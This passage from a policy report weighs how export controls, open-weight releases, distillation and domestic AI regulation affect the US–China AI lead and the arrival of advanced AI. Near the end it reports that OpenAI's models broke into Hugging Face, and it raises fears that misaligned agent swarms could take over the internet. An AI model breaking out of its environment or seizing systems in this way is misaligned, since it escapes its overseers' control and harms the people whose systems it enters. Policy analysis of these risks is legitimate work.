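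Suppose America has 11 times China's compute, and export controls cut China's compute by 10% by blocking chip sales. America's compute then rises by $1.7 \times 10\% / 11$, or about 1.5%. As in the earlier examples, America would otherwise arrive in month 24 and China in month 33, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. With the controls, America arrives 0.18 months (five or six days) sooner and China arrives 1.79 months later. The break-even rate is 0.09, the same as for the invented export controls in the earlier table.

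Blocking exports of chips that have already been made may not increase America's supply. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, because most customers wanted newer models. IFP found only weak evidence that American companies would have bought the H200s at the price offered to China. If they wouldn't have, blocking the sale to China gives America no extra chips and costs Nvidia about $19 billion. That could delay American AI if Nvidia spent less on designing new chips. But Nvidia expected to sell at least $1 trillion of newer chips through 2027, so any delay would probably be tiny.

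The table compares these possibilities. The delays to America in the last two rows are invented, and all shifts are in months.

| What happens when controls block the sale | America's date | China's date | Lead | When controls are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories are full, so America gets more chips | −0.18 | +1.79 | +1.97 | if $r$ is above 0.09 |
| The same, but 80% of China's progress comes from diffusion | −0.18 | +0.34 | +0.52 | if $r$ is above 0.35 |
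| Nobody else wants the chips, and Nvidia loses some revenue | +0.1 | +1.79 | +1.69 | at every $r$ |
| Lost revenue badly damages American research | +3 | +1.79 | −1.21 | if $r$ is below 2.5 |

The controls bring advanced AI sooner only when factories are full. When Nvidia loses some revenue instead, the controls delay the first arrival of advanced AI and widen the lead, so people who want either outcome should support them. The last row applies only if America loses more from the missing revenue than China loses from the missing chips, which is hard to believe when the industry has far more orders than it can fill. The same chip also can't have both effects, because Nvidia can sell the capacity to someone else when factories are full, and it loses the sale altogether only when nobody else wants the chip.

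The second row is approximate, because China would also copy some of what America did with its extra chips. Still, if diffusion is as high as Gan's model suggests, controls delay China much less than the compute figures imply. That gives people who mostly want delay more reason to oppose them. But Anthropic notes that developers need some compute even to copy a model by distillation, so a severe compute shortage could reduce diffusion too.

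The January rule allows only chip sales that take nothing from American users, so if officials enforced it perfectly, blocking those sales would never speed up American AI. But the rule includes no method for checking whether a sale meets this condition. IFP thinks the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China in early 2026 probably used capacity that would otherwise have served Americans. Sales that take capacity from Americans slow the leader, so someone who cares almost entirely about delay has a reason to welcome them.

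Controls on memory and on rented chips have similar effects. While high-bandwidth memory is scarce, American chip designers can use whatever their Chinese rivals can't buy. A data centre in Malaysia that loses its Chinese customers can look for American ones. American AI development therefore speeds up slightly. The gain is smaller than calculated if companies use the extra computing power to serve customers instead of doing research.

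### Do shortages make China stronger?

Some critics of controls expect them to backfire. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the money and experience to improve. Developers with few chips also have a strong reason to find methods that need less compute. Over time, China might become a stronger competitor than it would have been with free access to American chips.

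Chinese developers mostly talk as if the chip shortage is hurting them. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry that a lack of compute will put them further behind, and that they blame export controls. One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. This evidence may be biased, because Anthropic chose the quotations and wants tighter controls, and the executives want more chips. But their companies also ordered more than two million H200s and paid to train models abroad, which suggests they are short of compute.

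This shows that each company wants more chips, but not that China as a whole would be better off importing them. Every company might prefer Nvidia's chips even if all of them would benefit later from a strong Huawei. Beijing seems to think they would, because it is keeping out chips that its own companies badly want. It might also fear that Washington would cut off the supply again or hide something in the chips.

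China also began pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the American controls, with its Made in China 2025 strategy and a large national chip fund, so it would probably have spent heavily on chips anyway. The controls may have increased that spending or made it more urgent, but nobody knows by how much. To replace a million missing H200s, Chinese factories would have to produce five times as much computing power as IFP expected from them in 2026, so even a very successful response could take years to make up for the loss.

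Better methods could make up for missing chips sooner, because a developer can start using them immediately. In the earlier example, Chinese developers would need to get about 11% more out of each chip to offset a 10% loss of compute. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. That is a good reason to doubt that scarcity helps overall, but it doesn't rule out an 11% gain in efficiency.

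If the shortage produced better methods, it could also bring advanced AI sooner everywhere. Chinese companies often publish their models, and American companies can use the same ideas with far more compute. Suppose Chinese developers made up the whole loss and American companies copied half of the improvement. China would then reach advanced AI when it would have without the controls, and America would reach it about 0.8 months sooner, counting its extra chips. The break-even rate would rise from 0.09 to 1. Better methods are therefore a bigger problem for people who want to delay AI than for people who want a longer lead, though the critics who usually raise this problem worry about the lead.

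The record so far doesn't settle the dispute, because we can't observe how Chinese AI would have progressed without the controls. The United States began its main chip controls in October 2022, and Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. Critics can point out that the gap hasn't become very large despite the controls. Supporters can answer that China would have caught up without them.

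The evidence seems to favor supporters of the controls over the next few years. China's disadvantage in compute is large, and its companies pay heavily to reduce it. A backfire becomes more plausible over ten years, because chip factories take a long time to build and improve.

### Chips matter sooner than the machines that make them

A company can install a chip within months of buying it, so if the United States blocks a chip sale in late 2026, the loss will mostly affect China in 2027. Blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine takes longer to have an effect, because the machine has to go into a factory that can produce good chips in large numbers. A new factory takes two or three years in Taiwan, and TSMC's first one in Arizona took about five years from announcement to production. Blocking a machine sale in late 2026 would therefore reduce China's chip supply mainly from about 2030.

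In an online debate, one writer argued that chip policy hardly affects who benefits from AI. The writer reasoned that if powerful AI comes very soon, new factories will open too late to matter, and if it comes slowly, which countries use it well will matter more. An analyst who works on export controls replied that this ignored the cases in between, and that controls could matter a great deal if powerful AI arrives between 2025 and 2035. The writer accepted that restricting chips probably matters more than they had first argued, but remained doubtful about policies on where factories are built.

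Chip controls would have time to matter even if advanced AI arrived at the end of 2027. If a country's compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year, so three quarters of its compute at the end of 2027 will come from chips it received that year. Controls on chipmaking machines, however, would have almost no effect by then.

For an arrival at the end of 2031, the comparison reverses. Even if compute only doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up about 3% of the total by then. Selling China extra H200s now would barely affect its compute at that date, though they might help it make discoveries in the meantime. Keeping chips from China would matter most in 2030 and 2031, but chipmaking machines that China bought today could be producing chips for it by then.

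| When advanced AI arrives | Effect of blocking chips now | Effect of blocking machines now |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | large | almost none |
| End of 2031 | small, unless the controls continue | large |
| After 2035 | very small | uncertain, because China may have its own machines |

The last row is the most uncertain. Participants in the debate expected China to catch up significantly in chipmaking after 2035. One cited a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. But chipmaking depends on skills that took decades to develop, and more spending may not produce them quickly. Someone who shares the median expert's forecast of 2050 has little reason to care how many H200s China buys this year.

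The two kinds of control also affect each other. If America blocks chips but sells machines, Chinese chipmakers get a protected market and the equipment to supply it. If it sells chips but blocks machines, China gets more compute now but stays dependent on foreign factories. The first combination is more likely to backfire. The second could suit someone who thinks advanced AI is several years away, but would be a serious mistake if advanced AI arrived in 2027.

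### Controls as preparation for a worldwide limit

Controls could also help people who want delay, by making a future limit on AI enforceable. Large chip purchases are easier for governments to track than researchers' ideas, especially while the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes almost 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

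Some of the tools for enforcing a worldwide limit already exist. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses. Governments could use a similar system to check whether anyone had enough compute to break an agreement. Export rules alone couldn't enforce a worldwide limit, because they don't restrict American companies at home. The United States would also have to accept inspections and caps on its own data centres.

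This benefit could easily outweigh the time lost to controls. In the earlier example with full factories, controls bring the first arrival of advanced AI forward by 0.18 months. If governments could agree on a limit that delayed advanced AI by three years, controls would make up for the lost time by raising the chance of such a limit by half a percentage point.

Controls could also make the limit less likely. Chinese official writers already cite export controls as a reason for mistrust, and a government that feels shut out may refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. If the chance of an agreement fell by half a percentage point, the original loss would double. Nobody can measure changes that small, so people who want delay will have to judge which effect is larger.

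The answer probably depends on how Washington uses the controls. It could offer China chips in return for inspections or limits, ideally housing the chips in data centres that both governments could monitor. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Trump seemed to have got nothing from China in return when he announced the H200 sales. Selling chips without conditions gives up a bargaining tool and leaves more compute in places that inspectors would have to check under a future agreement.

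Chinese self-sufficiency would also weaken the plan. Once China can make advanced chips with its own machines, other countries can no longer enforce a limit on it by cutting off supplies, and would need its consent. Controls on chipmaking machines may delay self-sufficiency, while controls on chips could hasten it by sending more business to Huawei. Someone who wants controls mainly to prepare for a worldwide limit should therefore care more about controls on machines, even though controls on chips affect the lead faster.

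## What do open-weight releases do to speed and to the gap?

A country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to download one if a company has published the weights.

An open-weight release affects speed and lead differently depending on which bloc publishes it. An American release can help China catch up. A Chinese release gives American companies China's methods, but it also offers their customers a cheaper alternative. That competition may leave the companies with less money for research, or it may make them hurry.

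### The best open models are Chinese

In 2023, the American policy writers Schneider and Mittelsteadt thought openness might erase America's advantage in software, because China and the West would have equal access to the best models if those came from open-source developers. At the time, Meta was licensing its most advanced models to Chinese companies.

By late 2026, Chinese companies were publishing better open-weight models than American companies were. Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first matched each open one in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon had published its weights only two days earlier.

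Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model in cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally and haven't released.

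### When an American company publishes

Ergo probably gives Chinese developers very little, because Moonshot had published a stronger model a month earlier. An American release shrinks the lead only if it contains something that Chinese developers don't already have. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, Chinese developers would have it that day, and the American lead at that level of capability would disappear.

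An open-weight release could speed up or slow down America's own progress. Outside developers might find improvements that the company that released the model could use, which would bring the next level of capability sooner. The release would then be bad for people who want delay and for people who want a longer lead. But a company that gives away its best model loses sales, and if it has to cut its research budget as a result, the release delays advanced AI. People with a low enough $r$ might then welcome the release.

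American companies may publish more model weights in future. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American lab resumed publishing weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington considered but rejected a ban. A ban on publishing the best American models would protect the lead, but a ban that covered models like Ergo would barely affect it and would leave American developers who want open models more dependent on Chinese ones.

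### When a Chinese company publishes

American companies already learn from Chinese releases. *America First* notes that several techniques pioneered in China have become central to the design of American models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models. The techniques matter more for total speed than the products do, since a start-up can build a popular product on a Chinese model without bringing the next frontier model any closer.

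Chinese releases may also take revenue from frontier companies. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. They describe a widespread fear that similar but much cheaper open models would destroy the leading companies' profit margins. Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer service did at the end of March.

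That shows heavy demand, but not that the leading companies are earning less than they otherwise would. In May, Anthropic said businesses were adopting Chinese open models more slowly than closed frontier models. If lost sales did cut American research compute by 10%, an arrival in month 24 would be delayed to about month 25.3, again assuming that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

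Companies might instead respond to cheap competition by moving faster, as Anthropic expects them to when Chinese rivals are close behind. Chinese companies can also learn from one another's releases, which would speed up China's progress.

The table separates these effects. The numbers are invented, and all shifts are in months.

| What happens | America's date | China's date | Lead | When the release is good |
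|---|---|---|---|---|
| America publishes its best model, and outsiders improve it | −0.1 | −1 | −0.9 | never |
| America publishes its best model, and lost sales slow its research | +0.3 | −1 | −1.3 | if $r$ is below 0.23 |
| America publishes a model that is weaker than China's | 0 | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| China publishes, and American companies copy its methods | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | if $r$ is above 1 |
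| China publishes, and American companies lose sales | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | if $r$ is below 1 |
| China publishes, and American companies hurry | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | if $r$ is above 1 |
| China publishes, and other Chinese companies learn from it | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | never |

One Chinese release can have several of these effects at once. If American companies copy its methods and lose sales, and other Chinese companies learn from it, America arrives 0.3 months later and the lead shrinks by 0.8 months. The release is then good for anyone with an $r$ below about 0.38. If American companies also hurry, they arrive 0.2 months sooner than without the release, and the lead still shrinks by 0.3 months, so the release is bad at every $r$. People who want delay should therefore find out how American companies respond to cheap competition before welcoming such a release.

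Chinese companies may stop publishing the weights of their best models. Anthropic thinks they are moving in that direction, and Epoch AI's data partly support this. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025, but it offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026 only as online services. However, at least one leading Chinese company was still publishing the weights of a very strong model later that year, when Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026.

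### Less time for safety

The best-known analysis of openness, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), predates all of these models. Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought this would plausibly speed up AI, because researchers could build on each other's work and would duplicate less of it. A rule that forced companies to publish might instead slow AI down, because they would earn less from their discoveries and might invest less in research.

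Bostrom thought a little more openness would change the pace of research only modestly. He was more worried that it would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can build systems near the frontier.

Suppose a developer has a working AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way to control it. It can do this and still be first if it leads by eight months, but with a three-month lead it has to choose between safety and first place. Bostrom also imagined a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slower system until it found a better method, but one in a close race might not dare to.

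On this account, openness brings advanced AI slightly sooner and makes the lead much shorter, which is bad at every positive $r$. But Bostrom saw benefits that the formula leaves out. Outsiders could study the most advanced systems and correct the developers' mistakes about safety. He thought this would help safety more than capability, because people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness would also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and developers who expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to race.

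He suggested that a project might get some of the benefits while giving up little by publishing early and stopping later. Early discoveries will probably have spread by the final stage of the race. But a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised to share. For anyone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, the early period is also nearly over.

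An open-weight release also reveals less than the openness Bostrom had in mind. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. A competitor can use such a model immediately but can't easily reproduce its training. Open weights may therefore shorten the lead less than full publication would, and also give outside safety researchers less to examine.

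### When publishing everything slows everyone down

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a more extreme kind of openness. In his model, if every company immediately published all its findings about AI capabilities, the companies would slow down to the pace they would choose together.

To see why, consider what it takes to persuade one of his three racing companies to accept another month of delay. The delay has to reduce the total hazard by at least

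$$Nd + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.25\% + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 8.25\%.$$

$N$ is the number of companies and $d$ is their monthly discount rate, a measure of their impatience. $\pi$ is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps a company win it. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the total. The rest comes from the discount rate, which is multiplied by three because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

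With full publication, every discovery reaches all the companies at once, so none of them can get ahead. Research no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize, so the 7.5 points disappear. The companies also share a single frontier, so extra research by one company moves everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as before and adds a third as much hazard. Each company therefore weighs danger against impatience as the whole industry would, and accepts a month of delay even if it reduces the hazard by only 0.25%. Capability research falls to 0.06% of compute, as it would under the common limit described earlier.

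Real releases are closer to Bostrom's case, where developers can't slow down because somebody else would take the lead, than to Gan's, where there is no lead to take. Companies publish late and keep some research private, so they can still gain by moving faster. In Gan's model, a three-month head start improves a company's odds against each rival by about 25%.

The result also depends on companies responding to the danger as Gan assumes. His model uses the companies' average research effort, so sharing discoveries doesn't speed anything up by itself. If their discoveries added up completely and each company still used half its compute for capability research, his equations imply that they would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. A single company that didn't believe in the danger could also determine how fast all three progress. If it used half its compute for capability research while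 the other two did none, all three would finish in about 25 months.

Foreign rivals are a more serious problem, and Gan leaves them out of this model. With 0.06% of compute, American research would run at about 3.5% of full speed. In his two-country simulation, America has to maintain about 13% of full speed to stay ahead of China permanently. Chinese companies could read everything the Americans published, add their own research and overtake them. Full publication in America alone would therefore suit only people with a low $r$, and even they would lose much of the delay once China took the lead. For the plan to work, Chinese companies would have to publish everything too, or American companies would need a way to share discoveries with each other without letting them reach China.

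### Distillation as unwilling openness

A company that keeps its weights secret can still let others copy much of what its model can do, because anyone who can buy access can try to distil the model by training another one on its outputs. Selling access therefore has some of the same effects as publishing the weights.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation makes their development much faster and cheaper. They also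 say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

At least some of the advisory's details look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The mismatch in dates doesn't disprove the main accusation, but it is a reason to doubt the advisory's precision.

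According to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. It isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

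Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The Chinese government encourages distillation partly to make AI cheap enough for factories. Much of this work produces small models for particular tasks, which helps China use AI more widely but does little to bring its next frontier model closer.

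People disagree about how much of China's catching up comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

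How much America could gain by stopping distillation depends heavily on how much of the diffusion it accounts for. In the earlier example, China is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress through diffusion. If distillation accounts for 60% of that diffusion, ending it would widen the lead to about ten months after a year and eventually to 15. If it accounts for only 10%, the lead would never grow beyond 6.7 months.

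Stopping distillation slows China without bringing the first arrival forward, so it helps people who want a longer lead and is roughly neutral for people who want delay. The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Detecting distillers may be difficult, because a few thousand good answers can be useful and are easy to hide among the trillions of tokens companies process every day. Companies that look too hard may also give worse answers to honest customers.

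### Misuse by third parties

Criminals and terrorists can download an open model too. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove its safeguards. The developer can't take back copies already downloaded. If open models are six to seven months behind in cyber skills, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before attackers can run a similar model without supervision. Some of these models have weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than the leading American models did.

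Speed and lead leave out the harm people could do with an open-weight model, and that harm could easily reverse a verdict based on timing. Suppose a Chinese release delays America by half a month through lost sales and has no other effect on either country's progress. Dev, who thinks there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI, would value that delay at about 1.3 points on his scale, where losing control is worth minus 100. He should still oppose the release if he thinks it adds a 2% chance that somebody will use the model to cause an equally bad disaster, because that risk subtracts 2 points.

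## Does regulation at home slow the world or hand over the lead?

An American law binds companies that work in America. If it slows them down without affecting Chinese developers, its break-even rate is 1, as in the earlier examples, however strict it is. But a stricter law has a larger effect on both speed and lead. A rule that delays the frontier by a few days barely changes either, while one that delays it by five months could use up most of the American lead.

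Much of the argument has nevertheless been about light rules. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that never became law. Supporters warned that America would lose the AI race to China without the ban, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, opposed safety regulation because he thought "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance.

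### What disclosure laws cost

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and allows only 72 hours for those reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, calls them transparency legislation.

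Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of such laws. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. A big company would pay higher wages, so he allows $25 million. That is about a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which he puts at $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% because he expected campaigners to ask next for chips that report their location and for outside audits, which Illinois has since required by law.

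With costs 2% higher, an American company could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times. Alexander thinks tenfold compute gives a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days. The earlier assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute leads to a similar estimate. American research would be about 1% slower, and an arrival in month 24 would come a week later.

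The lead may shrink by less than that week. In Gan's simple model with a six-month lead, it shrinks by the full week if China copies nothing, by a day and a half if half of China's progress comes from diffusion, and by less than half a day if 80% does. The break-even rates in these three cases are 1, about 5 and about 18.

Alexander also thinks safety laws could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. In Gan's model, if that cut diffusion by 1%, it would eventually add nearly two days to the lead. That is more than the rules would shorten it, as long as diffusion supplies at least half of China's progress. Tracking chips could lengthen the lead much more. Alexander cites a projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual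 rate. Neither measure would stop distillation, because a distiller only needs to buy access to the model.

Rohit Krishnan's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of these points but disputes the estimate of the burden. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, and Krishnan says it strains the business by far more than 2.5%. He expects safety staff to slow an AI company similarly, because researchers will have to coordinate with them. He also thinks that rules grow once they exist, as financial rules did after 2008, and that brilliant young researchers may avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. A commenter doubted the last point, saying that most of their many friends in AI research wanted to build AI with some care and that many had ended up at Anthropic.

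Krishnan is probably right that direct spending understates the burden, but he doesn't say by how much, and Alexander had already multiplied his first estimate by ten to allow for this. If the true burden were another ten times higher, at 20% of training costs, it would shorten the lead by one to two months. Alexander also considers ten rules that each add 10%, which together would multiply costs by about 2.6 and shorten the lead by five to ten months, possibly eliminating it. Since one disclosure law barely affects the lead, the more serious objection is that many heavier rules could follow.

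Krishnan thinks the answer depends on which future one expects. If America's compute advantage lasts, even six months of delay might be fine. If AI starts to improve itself while China is close behind, every month matters, and rules that significantly slow America would be a disaster. That second future looks nearer in late 2026 than it did when he wrote. That makes heavy rules more dangerous if one cares mostly about the lead, but a rule that adds a few days of delay is still a small burden, as his decision tree allows.

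Some laws unrelated to catastrophic risk may matter more for competition. Colorado's 2024 AI Act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates, and to let people appeal. Alexander expects this kind of law to deter small organisations from using AI at all. That would hardly affect how soon the US or China builds its best model, but it could help China if wide adoption matters more than having the best model.

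### Does dropping rules secure a lead?

Abiri, a law professor, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that oversight could never make a country safe enough to justify losing even a month. In this report's terms, that belief corresponds to an extremely high $r$. Abiri accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation fails to achieve it.

Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. As noted earlier, such percentages can understate a lead, and the American one has lasted longer than his figures would lead one to expect. But his argument can hold even if the lead persists. If most Chinese progress comes from diffusion, speeding up American research by 1% brings advanced AI forward by a week but lengthens the lead by less than half a day, because China then has more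 to copy. Deregulation is a very inefficient way to extend the lead under those conditions.

Abiri also doubts that regulation slows innovation much. He cites a review of environmental rules which found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. The comparison gives some reason to expect AI rules to produce safer AI, but less reason to expect more capable AI. Fast diffusion also weakens his case for rules at home, because if Chinese developers can match an American model within months, people will soon be able to misuse a similar model that no American law covers.

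### Tests before release

In June 2026, Amodei proposed going beyond transparency and treating AI models more like aircraft, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval. Independent testers would examine any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models with unacceptable risks. Amodei warns against fixing the tests in too much detail. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he thinks a rigid list could easily lead a company to put 95% of its compliance effort into requirements that matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks.

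Requiring a test before release may hardly affect total speed, because a company can keep using the model for its own research during the test. The requirement could also widen the lead, since Chinese companies can't distil a model that isn't on sale yet. Suppose testing keeps each model off the market for a month, and that lost sales delay American research by 0.1 months while having nothing new to copy delays China by 0.3 months. The first arrival then comes 0.1 months later and the lead grows by 0.2 months, so the requirement is good at every positive $r$.

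For the same reason, it gives little protection against a system that escapes while the company is still using it internally. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well. That would slow the frontier directly, which brings back the conflict between speed and lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects bitter disputes over how to use it because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

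### Limits on pace

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the signatories. The letter says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Because it asks only for the ability to slow down, granting the request wouldn't by itself slow AI development in the US or a rival country.

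Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked for an actual slowdown, because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of AI agents that was more capable and just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating the pace among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

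Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk. He also said that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice either commercial advantage or America's lead. It is easy to see how companies could keep their commercial advantage, since their American rivals would slow down too, but keeping America's lead requires China to slow down as well.

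His November essay outlined legislation based on the idea. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and delay one large training run by at least six weeks.

Lifland estimates that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is probably longer because AI does a growing share of the research, so researchers lose more by having to use an older model. A 14-day wait throughout would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the training run would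 gain only two or three days, since other research would continue. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

Even the longer wait would therefore gain less than half of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for. But if China didn't slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would erase most or all of a four-month lead, the low end of the four-to-nine-month range. If the delay also slowed China by half as much, the lead would shrink by about two months.

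### Pacing and China

Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. His answer to worries about China, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress.

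Like the earlier package, this one combines regulation with export controls. In the earlier example, China would reach advanced AI in month 33. To keep its lead the same while it waits, America would have to delay China by 3.5 to 5 months, which would take controls that remove about 18% to 25% of China's compute. That seems achievable if Beijing doesn't respond, because China still depends heavily on imported and smuggled chips. If most of China's progress comes from copying, controls would have to remove much more compute, but waiting would also shrink America's lead less.

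Lifland doubts that any domestic slowdown could last long enough to make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the Chinese government insisted on racing, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan America would give up some of its lead immediately in the hope of a much longer delay, whereas Amodei would keep most of the lead and accept a shorter delay.

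Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly because they have different views about alignment. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, while Lifland doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Clara and Dev differ in the same way in the earlier example.

### Why Sacks objects

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, doesn't want an approval system. In September, he told AI companies that they were free to slow down but shouldn't ask for anything in return, and that product liability should restrain them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026,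 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

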